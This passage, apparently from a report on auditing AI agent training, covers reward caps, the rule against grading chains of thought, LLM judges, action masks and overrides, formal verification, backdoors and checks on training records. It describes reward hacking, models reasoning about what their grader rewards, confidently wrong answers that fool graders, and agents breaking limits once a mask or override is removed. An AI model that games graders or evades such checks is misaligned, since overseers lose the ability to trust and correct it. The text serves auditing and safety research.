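It is only as good as the base distribution, though. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. An auditor can read $q$ from a settings file, but this question is harder to answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the method probably isn't worth the loss in performance, because weaker optimisation restricts the agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones.

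The same paper is more positive about myopic training, which limits what the reward may depend on by making no updates based on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in which myopic training, combined with approval of individual steps, avoided reward hacks (ways of earning reward that the developer didn't intend) that take several steps to set up. An ordinary discount only reduces the weight of later rewards, so an auditor should not mistake it for such a limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps later still counts for 37% of its value. To check a claim of myopic training, the auditor has to find which later rewards enter the update for each action.

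The argument about caps assumes an agent that deliberately maximises its expected reward, and training doesn't necessarily produce one. Training only makes some actions more probable, and with a capped reward, the pressure towards certainty fades as the agent improves but doesn't quite end. In groups of eight, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time has a failure in about 15% of its groups. At 99.9%, only 0.8% of groups contain a failure, and the rest produce no update. But normalisation amplifies the failures that do occur, so a single reward of 0 among seven rewards of 1 gets an advantage of -2.65.

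There is also some evidence that models reason about their reward. On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. This doesn't make them the maximisers described in the argument, but it makes a reward cap hard to rely on for keeping their behaviour modest.

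### The rule against grading the chain of thought

The best-known limit on what a reward may depend on is that graders must not see the model's chain of thought. This rule protects what OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls monitorability, which is higher when a model writes down its intention to cheat.

OpenAI and Anthropic both state a version of the rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning only, which the company expects to change. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that, with two exceptions, it does not train against chains of thought or against monitors that read the model's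 internal activations.

One exception is the error that exposed about 8% of rollouts to reward code. It affected three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The other exception occurred in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Some of the examples came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that selected them had access to the chains of thought. An auditor who read only the reward code would have missed this because no reward function was involved.

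Redwood Research lists two other exposures at Anthropic. The Opus 4.6 system card disclosed an earlier error that affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The Opus 4 exposure seems to have happened because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid training on the chain of thought.

Redwood Research also suggests two checks that would suit an outside auditor with access to the training system. One is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received, which would almost certainly reveal an error as common as the 8% one. If an error affected only 0.01% of samples, the chance of finding it this way would be about 1%, and the auditor would need to read some 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. Because the larger error was confined to three kinds of task, it also makes sense to sample each kind of task separately.

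The other check applies the definition of independence directly. The auditor takes recorded rollouts, changes only the chain of thought, and reruns the reward function to see whether the score changes. A program can do this for thousands of rollouts. If the grader is a language model whose scores vary between runs, the auditor first has to score the same rollout several times to measure that variation. A clear difference proves that the reward depends on the reasoning. If the scores stay the same, the reward may still depend on words that nobody tried. This check would catch the speed bonus in the code above, which the auditor might miss when reading the judge's input.

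A developer can pass both checks and still put pressure on the reasoning. Redwood Research thinks the accidents were not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. It guesses that the models sometimes think in the visible answer and don't distinguish strongly between it and their reasoning, so training on the answer also shapes the reasoning. Pressure can also come from how developers react to their monitors. Anthropic doesn't train directly against its monitors, but it does change its training when they detect a problem. An auditor can't see either influence in the reward code.

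*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no labels and no monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Such training would break the rule that no reward may depend on the reasoning, but it would serve the rule's purpose, so not everyone would want the rule to be absolute. An auditor therefore needs the developer's exact wording, because the method is compatible with "no reward punishes what the model admits in its chain of thought" but not with "no grader sees the chain of thought".

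### Putting the limits in writing

The confusion over Opus 4 shows that code isn't enough when nobody has written down what the reward should be. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a standard document for this. A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), describes the data, the model and the optimisation problem as the three basic elements of any machine learning task. Datasheets already document data, and model cards document models. A Reward Report, which the developer would write in advance, would document what the system optimises and its intended and demonstrable performance.

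For the purchasing agent, such a report could state that the reward comes once per task, that its cap of 1 includes the speed bonus, and that no grader receives the reasoning. The auditor could compare each statement with the code. If the developer published a commitment to the report before training, it couldn't later change these claims to fit what happened. The report proves nothing about the run. Its main use for verification is to replace a vague assurance with claims that a particular line of code could disprove.

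### When another model computes the reward

In the code at the start of this section, most of the reward comes from the call to `judge`. If the judge is another language model, the cap still holds, because the clipping works on any number. But the auditor can't tell from the code which behaviour earns a high score. That depends on the judge's weights, and if the judge is a commercial service, even the developer may not have them.

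Developers know that graders can be fooled. In a test by Anthropic, its training monitors caught about 90% of known reward hacks. The hacks they didn't reliably catch included stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it. Anthropic also checks its training tasks for reward hacks before training, but it has not measured how well this works and knows that some faulty tasks got through.

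An auditor can test a judge instead of reading it, both before training and while a model is being trained on its scores. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) proposes a four-stage procedure for this and applies it to Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability $p$ that a response is harmful. In the main set-up, the reward on harmful requests is $1 - p$. Developers often send a judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge and trust the confident ones. The danger is therefore a confident miss, a harmful response that the judge rates as safe with high confidence and that nobody checks again.

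In the first stage, the developer fixes the question put to the judge and the confidence threshold before training starts. Lee and colleagues chose 0.93, the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 test items. In the second stage, they compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. The judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident errors made the model look less harmful.

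The third stage examines what happens during training. Lee and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO, and used two other judges only for measurement. They tracked how much harm Jev confidently passed, as a share of all responses to harmful requests. If this share rises significantly, the model is shifting toward harmful responses that Jev misses, and the reward fails the test. With the probability as reward, the share fell in all 11 runs according to the main reference judge, and significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%.

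They then changed only the reward, giving the model 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, instead of the probability. In both runs, which used Llama, the passed harm rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The old and new rewards came from the same judge and lay between 0 and 1, so an auditor who checked only the cap would have found no difference. A standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% with the 0-or-1 reward.

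The likely reason is that GRPO learns from differences between the rewards in a group. With the 0-or-1 reward, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful requests, so the model learned nothing from them. With probabilities, the share was 70% to 75%. Lee and colleagues add that rewards in the remaining groups had a standard deviation of 0.41 with the 0-or-1 reward and 0.06 with probabilities. If the training code divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, this difference in spread largely disappears before the update, so the difference in the share of groups with equal rewards may matter more.

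The result also depended on which judge measured it. When WildGuard, an open safety classifier, supplied the reward, the main reference judge's measurements showed no change in passed harm. The second judge's measurements showed a rise in both runs, which was significant in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then provided what the user had asked for.

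In the last stage, two people labelled 200 rollouts from the end of two Llama runs. They considered only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and the main reference judge had flagged to be harmful, so the automatic measurements had greatly overstated the problem. These labels are unreliable, because the two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance. Still, of the ten confidently passed responses that they labelled harmful, the stronger judge meant to catch Jev's mistakes missed all ten, and two frontier models caught one. A second model is therefore weak protection against harmful responses that the first one misses.

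These results are limited evidence about judges in general. Lee and colleagues fixed only the rule for the threshold in advance and derived the other criteria from the same experiments. The two models are small, and each main condition had only two runs. The procedure also doesn't guarantee a useful model. With the plain probability reward, Llama's answers to ordinary requests became worse than before training, until they added a reward for helpfulness. With that addition, the success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell to at most 3.3%.

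The checks are cheap, however. In a training run with the probability reward, the calls to the judge cost about two dollars. When Jev's maker released a new version, repeating the comparison on 4,324 items cost 14 cents. The new version had almost the same blind spot, with 29 confident misses instead of 30. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating this comparison and the training test after every update of a judge, and all four stages if the developer switches to a different judge. An auditor can hold a developer to this, or recompute the scores, only if the training record states which version of the judge scored each rollout.

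## Does a trained agent keep a constraint when the restriction is removed?

Suppose the purchasing agent never submitted a large order in training because the training environment blocked every attempt. The harness that customers use lacks this block, perhaps because the developer forgot it or believes the agent has learned the limit. The training record accurately shows 2,000 updates without a large order. Whether the agent will place one now depends on how the block worked. If it was an action mask, training may have taught the agent nothing about large orders.

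### What a mask does to the policy

A policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores $l_i$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Suppose an agent can order from its regular supplier (score 2), ask a human (score 1) or place a large order (score 0). A softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a mask replaces the large order's score with a very large negative number before the softmax, the probabilities become 73%, 27% and 0%.

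The mask also changes what the agent learns. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which the agent has four equally likely actions, takes the first, and gets a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update pushes the four actions' scores in the direction (0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25). With the third action masked, the direction is (0.67, -0.33, 0, -0.33). The third score gets no push because the mask replaces it with a constant, so the score has no effect on the calculation. The agent therefore learns nothing about the masked action in that situation, including whether it is bad.

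If the developer now removes the mask from the purchasing agent, the large order has a probability of 9% at each step. The chance of at least one in 20 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)^{20} \approx 0.85.$$

This calculation assumes that the scores are the same at every step and that the masked score hasn't drifted during training. In a real network it can drift, because all the scores depend on the same hidden layers, and updates for other actions change those layers. If the mask applies only in some situations, training also updates the action's score directly in the others, and those updates affect its score in the masked situations too.

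Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured such effects in agents trained without a mask. In the game Craftax, one of the 43 actions is to descend, which works only on a staircase. Training lowered the action's score everywhere else, and this lowered its score on staircases too. The probability of descending there fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, even though the agents needed to descend.

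Training also changes the other scores. If it raises the regular supplier's score from 2 to 6, the large order's probability falls to 0.25% per step, or about 5% over 20 steps. Both the 5% and the 85% result from what the agent learned about other actions, not from a choice by the developer.

An auditor who has the weights can measure this without waiting for a violation. The auditor takes rollouts recorded with the mask on, and for each step $t$ computes the probability $p_t$ that the policy would give to the forbidden actions with the mask off. Then

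$$P(\text{at least one forbidden action}) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t (1 - p_t)\Big],$$

where the average is over the recorded rollouts. The formula works because, until its first forbidden action, the unmasked agent follows the same paths as the masked one and merely has a chance $p_t$ of leaving them at each step. With a language model, the auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways to write the same forbidden order.

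Whether training directly changes a masked action's score depends on how the masking is coded. In what Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, the agent picks its action with the mask on, but the update uses the unmasked probabilities. The update therefore lowers the masked action's score when the chosen action turned out well and raises it when the chosen action turned out badly. Huang and Ontañón didn't test those agents with the mask off, so it's unclear whether this teaches the agent to avoid the masked action. An auditor should still find out which version the developer used, because "we masked the action in training" describes both.

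### Tests with the mask removed

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in µRTS, a simplified strategy game. During training, a mask limited which units an agent could command and target. They used four map sizes and four random seeds, then tested the trained agents without the mask.

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Commands to an invalid unit, per game |
|---|---|---|---|
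| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

The last column is for games without the mask. These games last at most 200 steps, so on the 16×16 map at least four in five commands went to a unit that the mask would have ruled out. Huang and Ontañón emphasise that the agents still did something useful. That is worrying for an auditor, because the agents kept much of their skill while losing most of the constraint.

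They also trained agents with a small penalty for invalid commands instead of the mask. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 produced agents that earned the full return of 40 and almost never picked an invalid unit. On the three larger maps, penalised agents also avoided invalid units in all but one setting, but they learned very little else, and their returns never exceeded 1. Developers like masks for this reason, so an auditor will often find one.

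Zabounidis and colleagues report a steeper drop. Their best masked-only agents scored 45.6 in Craftax with the correct mask and -0.9 without it. The results table lists the second score under "predicted" masks, but these agents had no trained predictor, so it isn't entirely clear whether they ran with no mask or with a useless one. The likely cause of the drop is that the network barely separates situations where an action is valid from those where it isn't, and so tends to give the action similar scores in both. In masked agents, the internal representations of the two had a correlation of roughly 0.8 or more.

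Zabounidis and colleagues fixed much of this by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. When these predictions replaced the correct mask, agents scored 43.2, close to the 43.9 of agents trained without any mask. The predictor was about 99% accurate. A 1% failure rate is acceptable in a game but more serious for a spending limit, and a developer who relies on such a predictor has replaced a rule in code with learned behavior.

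In these games an invalid action mostly wastes a turn, but a forbidden purchase goes through and might help the agent finish its task. Removing the mask could therefore be worse than the game scores suggest.

### Agents trained with a safety override

Some developers use run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks each action the agent chooses and substitutes a safe one if the original would break a rule. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether agents come to depend on it. They trained 880 agents, using 10 random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and ran every final policy 100 times with it and 100 times without.

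The most informative task is docking a spacecraft in two dimensions. The craft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to about 0.2 at the target. The table shows agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and one type of override. All figures are from tests with the override off.

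| Training | Successful dockings | Steps in violation | Steps per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| Penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Override | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| Override, with a penalty when it intervenes | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |
| Override, with its action recorded as the agent's | 0% | 18 | 18 |

Agents trained with the override alone docked almost as often without it (83%) as with it (85%). But without the override, these agents broke the speed rules in two thirds of their steps, more than agents trained with no safety measure. Docking success alone would therefore not show that they still needed the override.

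A probable reason is that when the override replaced an unsafe action with a safe one, the training data still paired the unsafe action with the reward from the safe one. The unsafe action therefore got credit for a good result. Penalizing each intervention removes that credit and, in the table, nearly eliminates the violations.

Training with a penalty doesn't always teach agents to do without the override. With a second type of override, which simulates a backup controller to decide when to intervene, agents trained without a penalty fell from 92% success to 34% when the override was off. Agents trained with the penalty fell from 73% to 46%, and they still broke the rules in 148 steps per test. On the three-dimensional version of the task, agents trained with the same override and penalty did as well with the override off (92%) as with it on (89%). How much agents depended on the override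 also varied between random seeds within a configuration.

On the simplest task, balancing a pendulum, agents trained with an override and no penalty didn't depend on the override. The reward already favours an upright pendulum, which is what the safety rule requires. However, when the data recorded the override's actions as the agent's own, agents that had lasted all 200 steps with the override lasted 65 on average without it.

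Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with an override always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it, and that penalizing violations without an override was the most effective approach overall. Training with a penalty requires letting the agent commit violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but less acceptable when the agent is handling real money.

The purchasing agent could develop the same problem from a refusal check in its training harness. Suppose it tries to order for 5,000 euros, gets a refusal, buys something cheaper and earns the full reward. If that attempt did better than the rest of its group, the update makes every action in it more likely, including the 5,000-euro order. The networks in these experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units, so the numbers are weak evidence about language models, but training assigns credit this way in both. The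 auditor should look for refused actions in the training record and check how much reward the agent lost for them.

### Limits on average cost

Developers can also put the constraint into the training objective as a separate quantity. Each rollout $\tau$ gets a task reward $R(\tau)$ and a safety cost $C(\tau)$, and training looks for

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d.$$

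A common method uses the same penalty $\lambda C(\tau)$, but raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it while the cost is below. The developer then chooses $d$, an amount in euros, instead of guessing how large the penalty should be.

The constraint still applies only to an average. Let $C$ be the amount by which a purchase exceeds the company's limit, and let $d$ be 10 euros. An agent that overspends by 10 euros on every task satisfies the constraint. So does an agent that overspends by 10,000 euros on one task in 1,000 and otherwise behaves perfectly. Since costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

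$$P(C \ge c) \le \frac{d}{c},$$

so the constraint does limit how often large violations happen. For $c = 10{,}000$ the bound is one in 1,000, which is exactly what the second agent does.

Testing may not reveal the difference. With 200 test tasks, there is an 82% chance of seeing no violation by the second agent. In that case its measured average cost would be zero, and the first agent would look worse.

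The developer could instead set $C$ to 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the probability of a violation, but the size of the violation no longer counts. The developer could also limit the average cost over the worst 1% of tasks, which is 10 euros for the first agent and 1,000 euros for the second. None of these versions rules out a single bad rollout. They also hold only for the training tasks, and only as far as training succeeded, so the auditor needs the costs measured at the end of the run as well as the value of $d$.

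### How to calculate the risk

An auditor who has a model of how the environment responds to each action can calculate a policy's risk instead of estimating it from tests. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the model gives the probability of each next state after that action. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the actions gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The resulting table of probabilities is a Markov chain, in which no choices remain.

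Take a version of the purchasing agent with no refusal check and three states: working, done and over the limit. While working, it chooses between two sellers. Its regular supplier completes the order 90% of the time and is otherwise out of stock, which returns the agent to work. An online marketplace completes the order within the limit 95% of the time, but in the other 5% a hidden surcharge pushes it over. The policy picks the supplier with probability 0.8 and the marketplace with probability 0.2. From the working state, the chances are therefore:

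- still working: 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08
- done: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91
- over the limit: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

Let $x$ be the probability that the agent ever goes over the limit. It can do so immediately, or return to work and face the same odds again, so

$$x = 0.01 + 0.08x, \qquad x = \frac{0.01}{0.92} \approx 1.09\%.$$

If a mask had hidden the marketplace during training, the result would be zero with the mask on and 1.09% with it removed.

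The calculation is exact for the model, so its accuracy in practice depends on how well the model matches the real system. If the surcharge occurs 10% of the time, the answer doubles to 2.17%. The result also depends on how the auditor treats the policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares three approaches. The first considers only the policy's most likely action in each state, which in this example is always the supplier, so it would report no risk. The second ignores the policy and checks the whole model, which gives bounds that cover every possible policy, in this case 0% and 5%. The third uses the policy's actual probabilities and gives 1.09%.

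*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the method to a neural network trained to maintain three bridges on a shared budget. The tool builds only the states that the trained policy can reach, which saves a lot of memory. It found that the policy had a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years, compared with 0% for the best possible policy. The policy also focused far more on the first bridge than on the other two. The deterioration rates were invented, so the 3.5% figure does not apply to real bridges.

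A policy can achieve a good result and still be a poor policy. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), Gross analysed a treatment policy on a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy reached the highest survival probability possible in the model. Further analysis showed that it relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received, and much less on the patient's condition, so it might fail on patients unlike those in the records.

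Size is the main obstacle. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021), Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues checked an agent on a grid of 36 cells. The bridge model has 64 joint actions and 1,000 combinations of bridge conditions, before counting the budget and the date. A language model's state includes the text it has been given. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences of ten.

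An auditor could still use a coarse model like the three-state one and estimate the policy's choices from test runs. If the agent picked the marketplace in 20 of 100 runs, the true share could plausibly be between 12% and 28%, and the risk between 0.7% and 1.5%. The result is a statistical estimate, and it assumes that nothing else in the text affects the choice.

### Shields, network verifiers and simpler policies

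A shield is an override derived from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. It can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, like a mask, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Unlike the simple refusal check in the harness, it looks ahead. A spacecraft may be within the speed limit but already too fast to brake in time, so the shield has to keep it in states from which it can continue safely. The purchasing agent would need the same foresight before signing a contract whose later instalments exceed the budget. One of Hamilton and colleagues' overrides looks ahead by simulating a backup controller for up to 100 steps, and intervenes if any step would be unsafe.

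If its model is correct, a shield that runs in deployment guarantees that the agent follows the rule, whatever the policy has learned. A shield that runs only in training has the same weakness as a mask or any other override. Shields are also hard to build for complicated environments. The shields in the docking experiments tracked four or six quantities, and in 2022 Hamilton and colleagues knew of only three training environments that came with such an override. By 2026, Gross could train the sepsis policy with a shield, but that model was also small enough to check completely.

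Neural-network verifiers examine the policy network without a model of the environment. The auditor specifies a set of inputs, such as all situations where the remaining budget is below 500 euros, and the verifier tries to prove that a forbidden action never gets the highest score in that set. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Each unit therefore has two modes, so trying every combination for 300 units would mean checking up to $2^{300}$ cases. To avoid this, verifiers calculate the range of values that each layer can produce and split into cases only where the ranges are too loose to show whether the forbidden action can score highest.

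A standard test case is an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks have 300 such units each. Verifiers can also handle some image networks with millions of weights, but usually only for narrow claims, such as that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label. The language models behind agents are about a thousand times larger. The relevant inputs are also hard to define, because nobody has a formula for "all emails that might persuade the agent to overspend".

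If a network is too complicated to verify, an auditor can extract a simpler policy from it, such as a decision tree. The auditor records what the network does in many situations, fits the tree to those choices and proves the property for the tree. The proof applies to the network only where the two agree. If they agree on each step with 99% probability, independently of other steps, there is still an 18% chance that they differ at least once in 20 steps. Mistakes can also compound, because one different action can lead to situations in which the auditor never compared the two. Deploying the tree instead of the network would avoid these problems, but developers of language-model agents can't do that without losing most of the agent's usefulness.

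### Why inspecting the weights isn't enough

These methods fail on large models mostly because of the models' size, and better tools might help with that. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some behaviours can be hidden so that no efficient method can find them, even from a model's full weights. Its strongest proofs concern simple networks, so they don't show that anyone has hidden such a behaviour in a language model. Still, an auditor can't treat a clean inspection of the weights as proof that a model has no hidden behaviour.

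Inspecting the finished model therefore cannot replace evidence about how the developer trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verified training as one defence, and point out that it must cover the random numbers used in training as well as the code and data. Verified training works best when the developer only supplies computing power for a procedure that someone else has specified. When the developer designs the procedure, as is usual with commercial agents, the auditor also has to judge whether the procedure is sound.

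The training process also matters when nobody is hiding anything. Two purchasing agents might behave identically while a block on large orders is in place, even though one trained with a mask that removed large orders from its options and the other tried thousands of them and lost reward for each. The second agent is much more likely to respect the limit once the block is removed. An auditor can see this difference in a training record that includes the masks, the refused actions and the rewards that followed them.

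## How can an auditor tell whether a training record is true?

Suppose the purchasing agent's developer hands over a record of all 2,000 updates, with the reward cap of 1 in every settings file. The developer could have trained without the cap and written the record afterwards. The surest test would be to repeat the whole run and compare the final weights, but that takes as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Auditors therefore replay a sample of the updates and work out what they can conclude about the rest.

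### Sealing the record before sampling

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, set out an early version of the procedure for the German Federal Office for Information Security. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, worked out a more detailed one for fine-tuning. For the purchasing agent, it would go like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the starting weights and the data.
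2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and writes a short entry for every update. Each entry includes the digest of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder an entry without changing all later digests.
3. After the last update, the developer seals the record by publishing digests that cover all the entries and the final weights.
4. Only then does someone draw the random numbers that select the updates to check.
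5. For each selected update, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, confirms its digest, reruns the training from there and compares the result with the record. A missing file counts as a failure.

The replay takes the recorded rollouts as given, and whether they are genuine is a separate problem.

The source of the random numbers also matters, because a developer who draws them could keep drawing until the sample misses every false update. Xia and colleagues propose using a public beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals. The auditor combines the first number published after the seal with a digest from the record. This fails if the developer can seal several versions of the record and later present the one with the sample that suits them best, so the auditor should acknowledge a single seal before the beacon's number appears. Xia and colleagues'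 prototype generated the random numbers locally after sealing instead of using a beacon.

### Why weights aren't enough for a checkpoint

The optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight changes, usually stores information about earlier gradients. A simple optimiser stores a number $v$ for each weight. At each update it replaces $v$ with $0.9v + g$, where $g$ is the new gradient, and then changes the weight by $-0.01v$. Suppose $v$ is 1 at the checkpoint and the next gradient is 0.1. The new $v$ is 1.0, and the weight changes by -0.01. An auditor who replays this update with only the weights would have to start with $v = 0$ and would get a change of -0.001, which doesn't match the record even though the record is true.

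Xia and colleagues therefore also save the random-number state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser's step counters and the position in the data. Without the position in the data, the auditor wouldn't know which batch comes next.

Full checkpoints take up a lot of space. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for settling disputes about training, notes that the widely used Adam optimiser stores twice as much data as the weights themselves. A full checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights at 32-bit precision therefore takes about 96 gigabytes, and saving one every five updates during a run of 2,000 would take about 38 terabytes. Checkpoints are far smaller when developers fine-tune with LoRA, as many do, because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

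### The chance of catching a false update

Let $N$ be the number of updates, $k$ the number of false ones and $s$ the number that the auditor replays. The first update in the sample is honest with probability $(N-k)/N$. If it is, the second is honest with probability $(N-k-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. Multiplying these gives the probability that the sample misses every false update, so the chance of catching at least one is

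$$P = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{s-1} \frac{N-k-j}{N-j}.$$

The formula assumes that the developer can't change which updates are false after the draw, which is what the seal is for. It also assumes that a replay always recognises a false update. For the purchasing agent, with 300 of 2,000 updates replayed, it gives:

| False updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 80% |
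| 20 | 96% |

If all 300 replays match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 19 updates are false. If only one update is false, the auditor would have to replay 1,900 updates, nearly the whole run, to have a 95% chance of catching it.

These figures are for updates chosen one by one. With a checkpoint every five updates, replaying 60 complete blocks of five takes less computation, because the auditor checks every update that the computer reruns. The chance of detection is still about 96% if the 20 false updates are in 20 different blocks, but it falls to 48% if they fill four blocks.

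Berghoff found a more serious problem with blocks. The number of updates between two checkpoints is only the developer's claim. A developer could record five updates when there were 500, and the auditor would discover this only by replaying that block. The table therefore limits the number of false blocks, but not the amount of hidden training inside them. The auditor could first replay the blocks in which the weights changed unusually much, but the developer could also falsify neighbouring checkpoints to make the change look gradual.

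The harm a few false updates can do depends on the developer's aim. If lifting the reward cap helps only when it lasts for hundreds of updates, a sample of 300 will almost certainly expose it. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, may need far fewer false updates. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which a few data points were enough to plant one, although Berghoff thought in 2020 that a developer limited to a few poisoned examples might not achieve much. A handful of examples might, for instance, teach the purchasing agent to accept any price from one supplier. They could all fit in one batch, which the auditor would have a 15% chance of finding.

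### From Proof-of-Learning to Proof-of-Training-Data

The best-known early scheme is *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to settle disputes about who had trained a model. The owner keeps intermediate weights and the order of the training batches, and a verifier re-runs some of the training steps between the saved weights. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent a history that leads to them. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much work as training, so a thief would save no work by forging the record.

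That argument is weaker when a developer wants to hide a broken rule, because the developer may be willing to spend more on the false record than on the training. Researchers have also fooled Proof-of-Learning and other early schemes with forged records.

In 2023 Choi and colleagues defined a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data. Suppose a developer trains on data $D^*$ with settings $M^*$ and obtains the weights $W^*$, along with evidence $J^*$ such as checkpoints. A valid protocol gives the auditor a test $V$ such that

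$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } (D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*)] \ge 1 - \delta_1,$$
$$\Pr[V \text{ rejects } (D, M, J, W^*)] \ge 1 - \delta_2,$$

where both error rates are far below 1/2. The second line must hold for every false record with $D \ne D^*$ that anyone could feasibly compute, including at greater cost than the original run. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have achieved this. They offer several heuristic tests, which are meant to be cheap enough to apply to the whole record, and use replay for the parts that look suspicious.

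Their main test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. They measure this memorisation for a data point $d$ and weights $W$ as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W),$$

where $L$ is the model's error on $d$ and $\bar{L}$ is its average error on data that the developer kept out of training. If the average error is 3.0 and the error on $d$ is 2.8, memorisation is 0.2. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$ and then fade. The auditor computes it for a small sample of the data at several checkpoints and looks for the jump in the right place.

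Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and in public models with up to a billion. The pattern was clearer in larger models, but seemed weaker near the end of training. A sample of 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints. The test could also detect when a developer had skipped some of the declared data.

The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to one stretch of training, or 5% of computer code, the test showed nothing unusual. The weights had changed more than usual in that stretch, though, and a replay confirmed the difference. The researchers accept that a modest addition in a few places would escape all their tests.

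Choi and colleagues also restrict the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. Otherwise, a developer could look for a second dataset and a convenient order that seem to explain the same final weights. The random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, has to be

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the data points, $\circ$ joins the digests together, and $r$ is a short random number that the developer may choose. Changing one character in one example produces a different seed and therefore a completely different data order. The memorisation test then shows whether the model learned the data in the order that the declared dataset requires.

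These tests use as little as 1.3% of the computation of the original run, excluding any replay. The rule for the seed requires the developer to have all the data before training starts. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol therefore doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't cover most of the purchasing agent's training.

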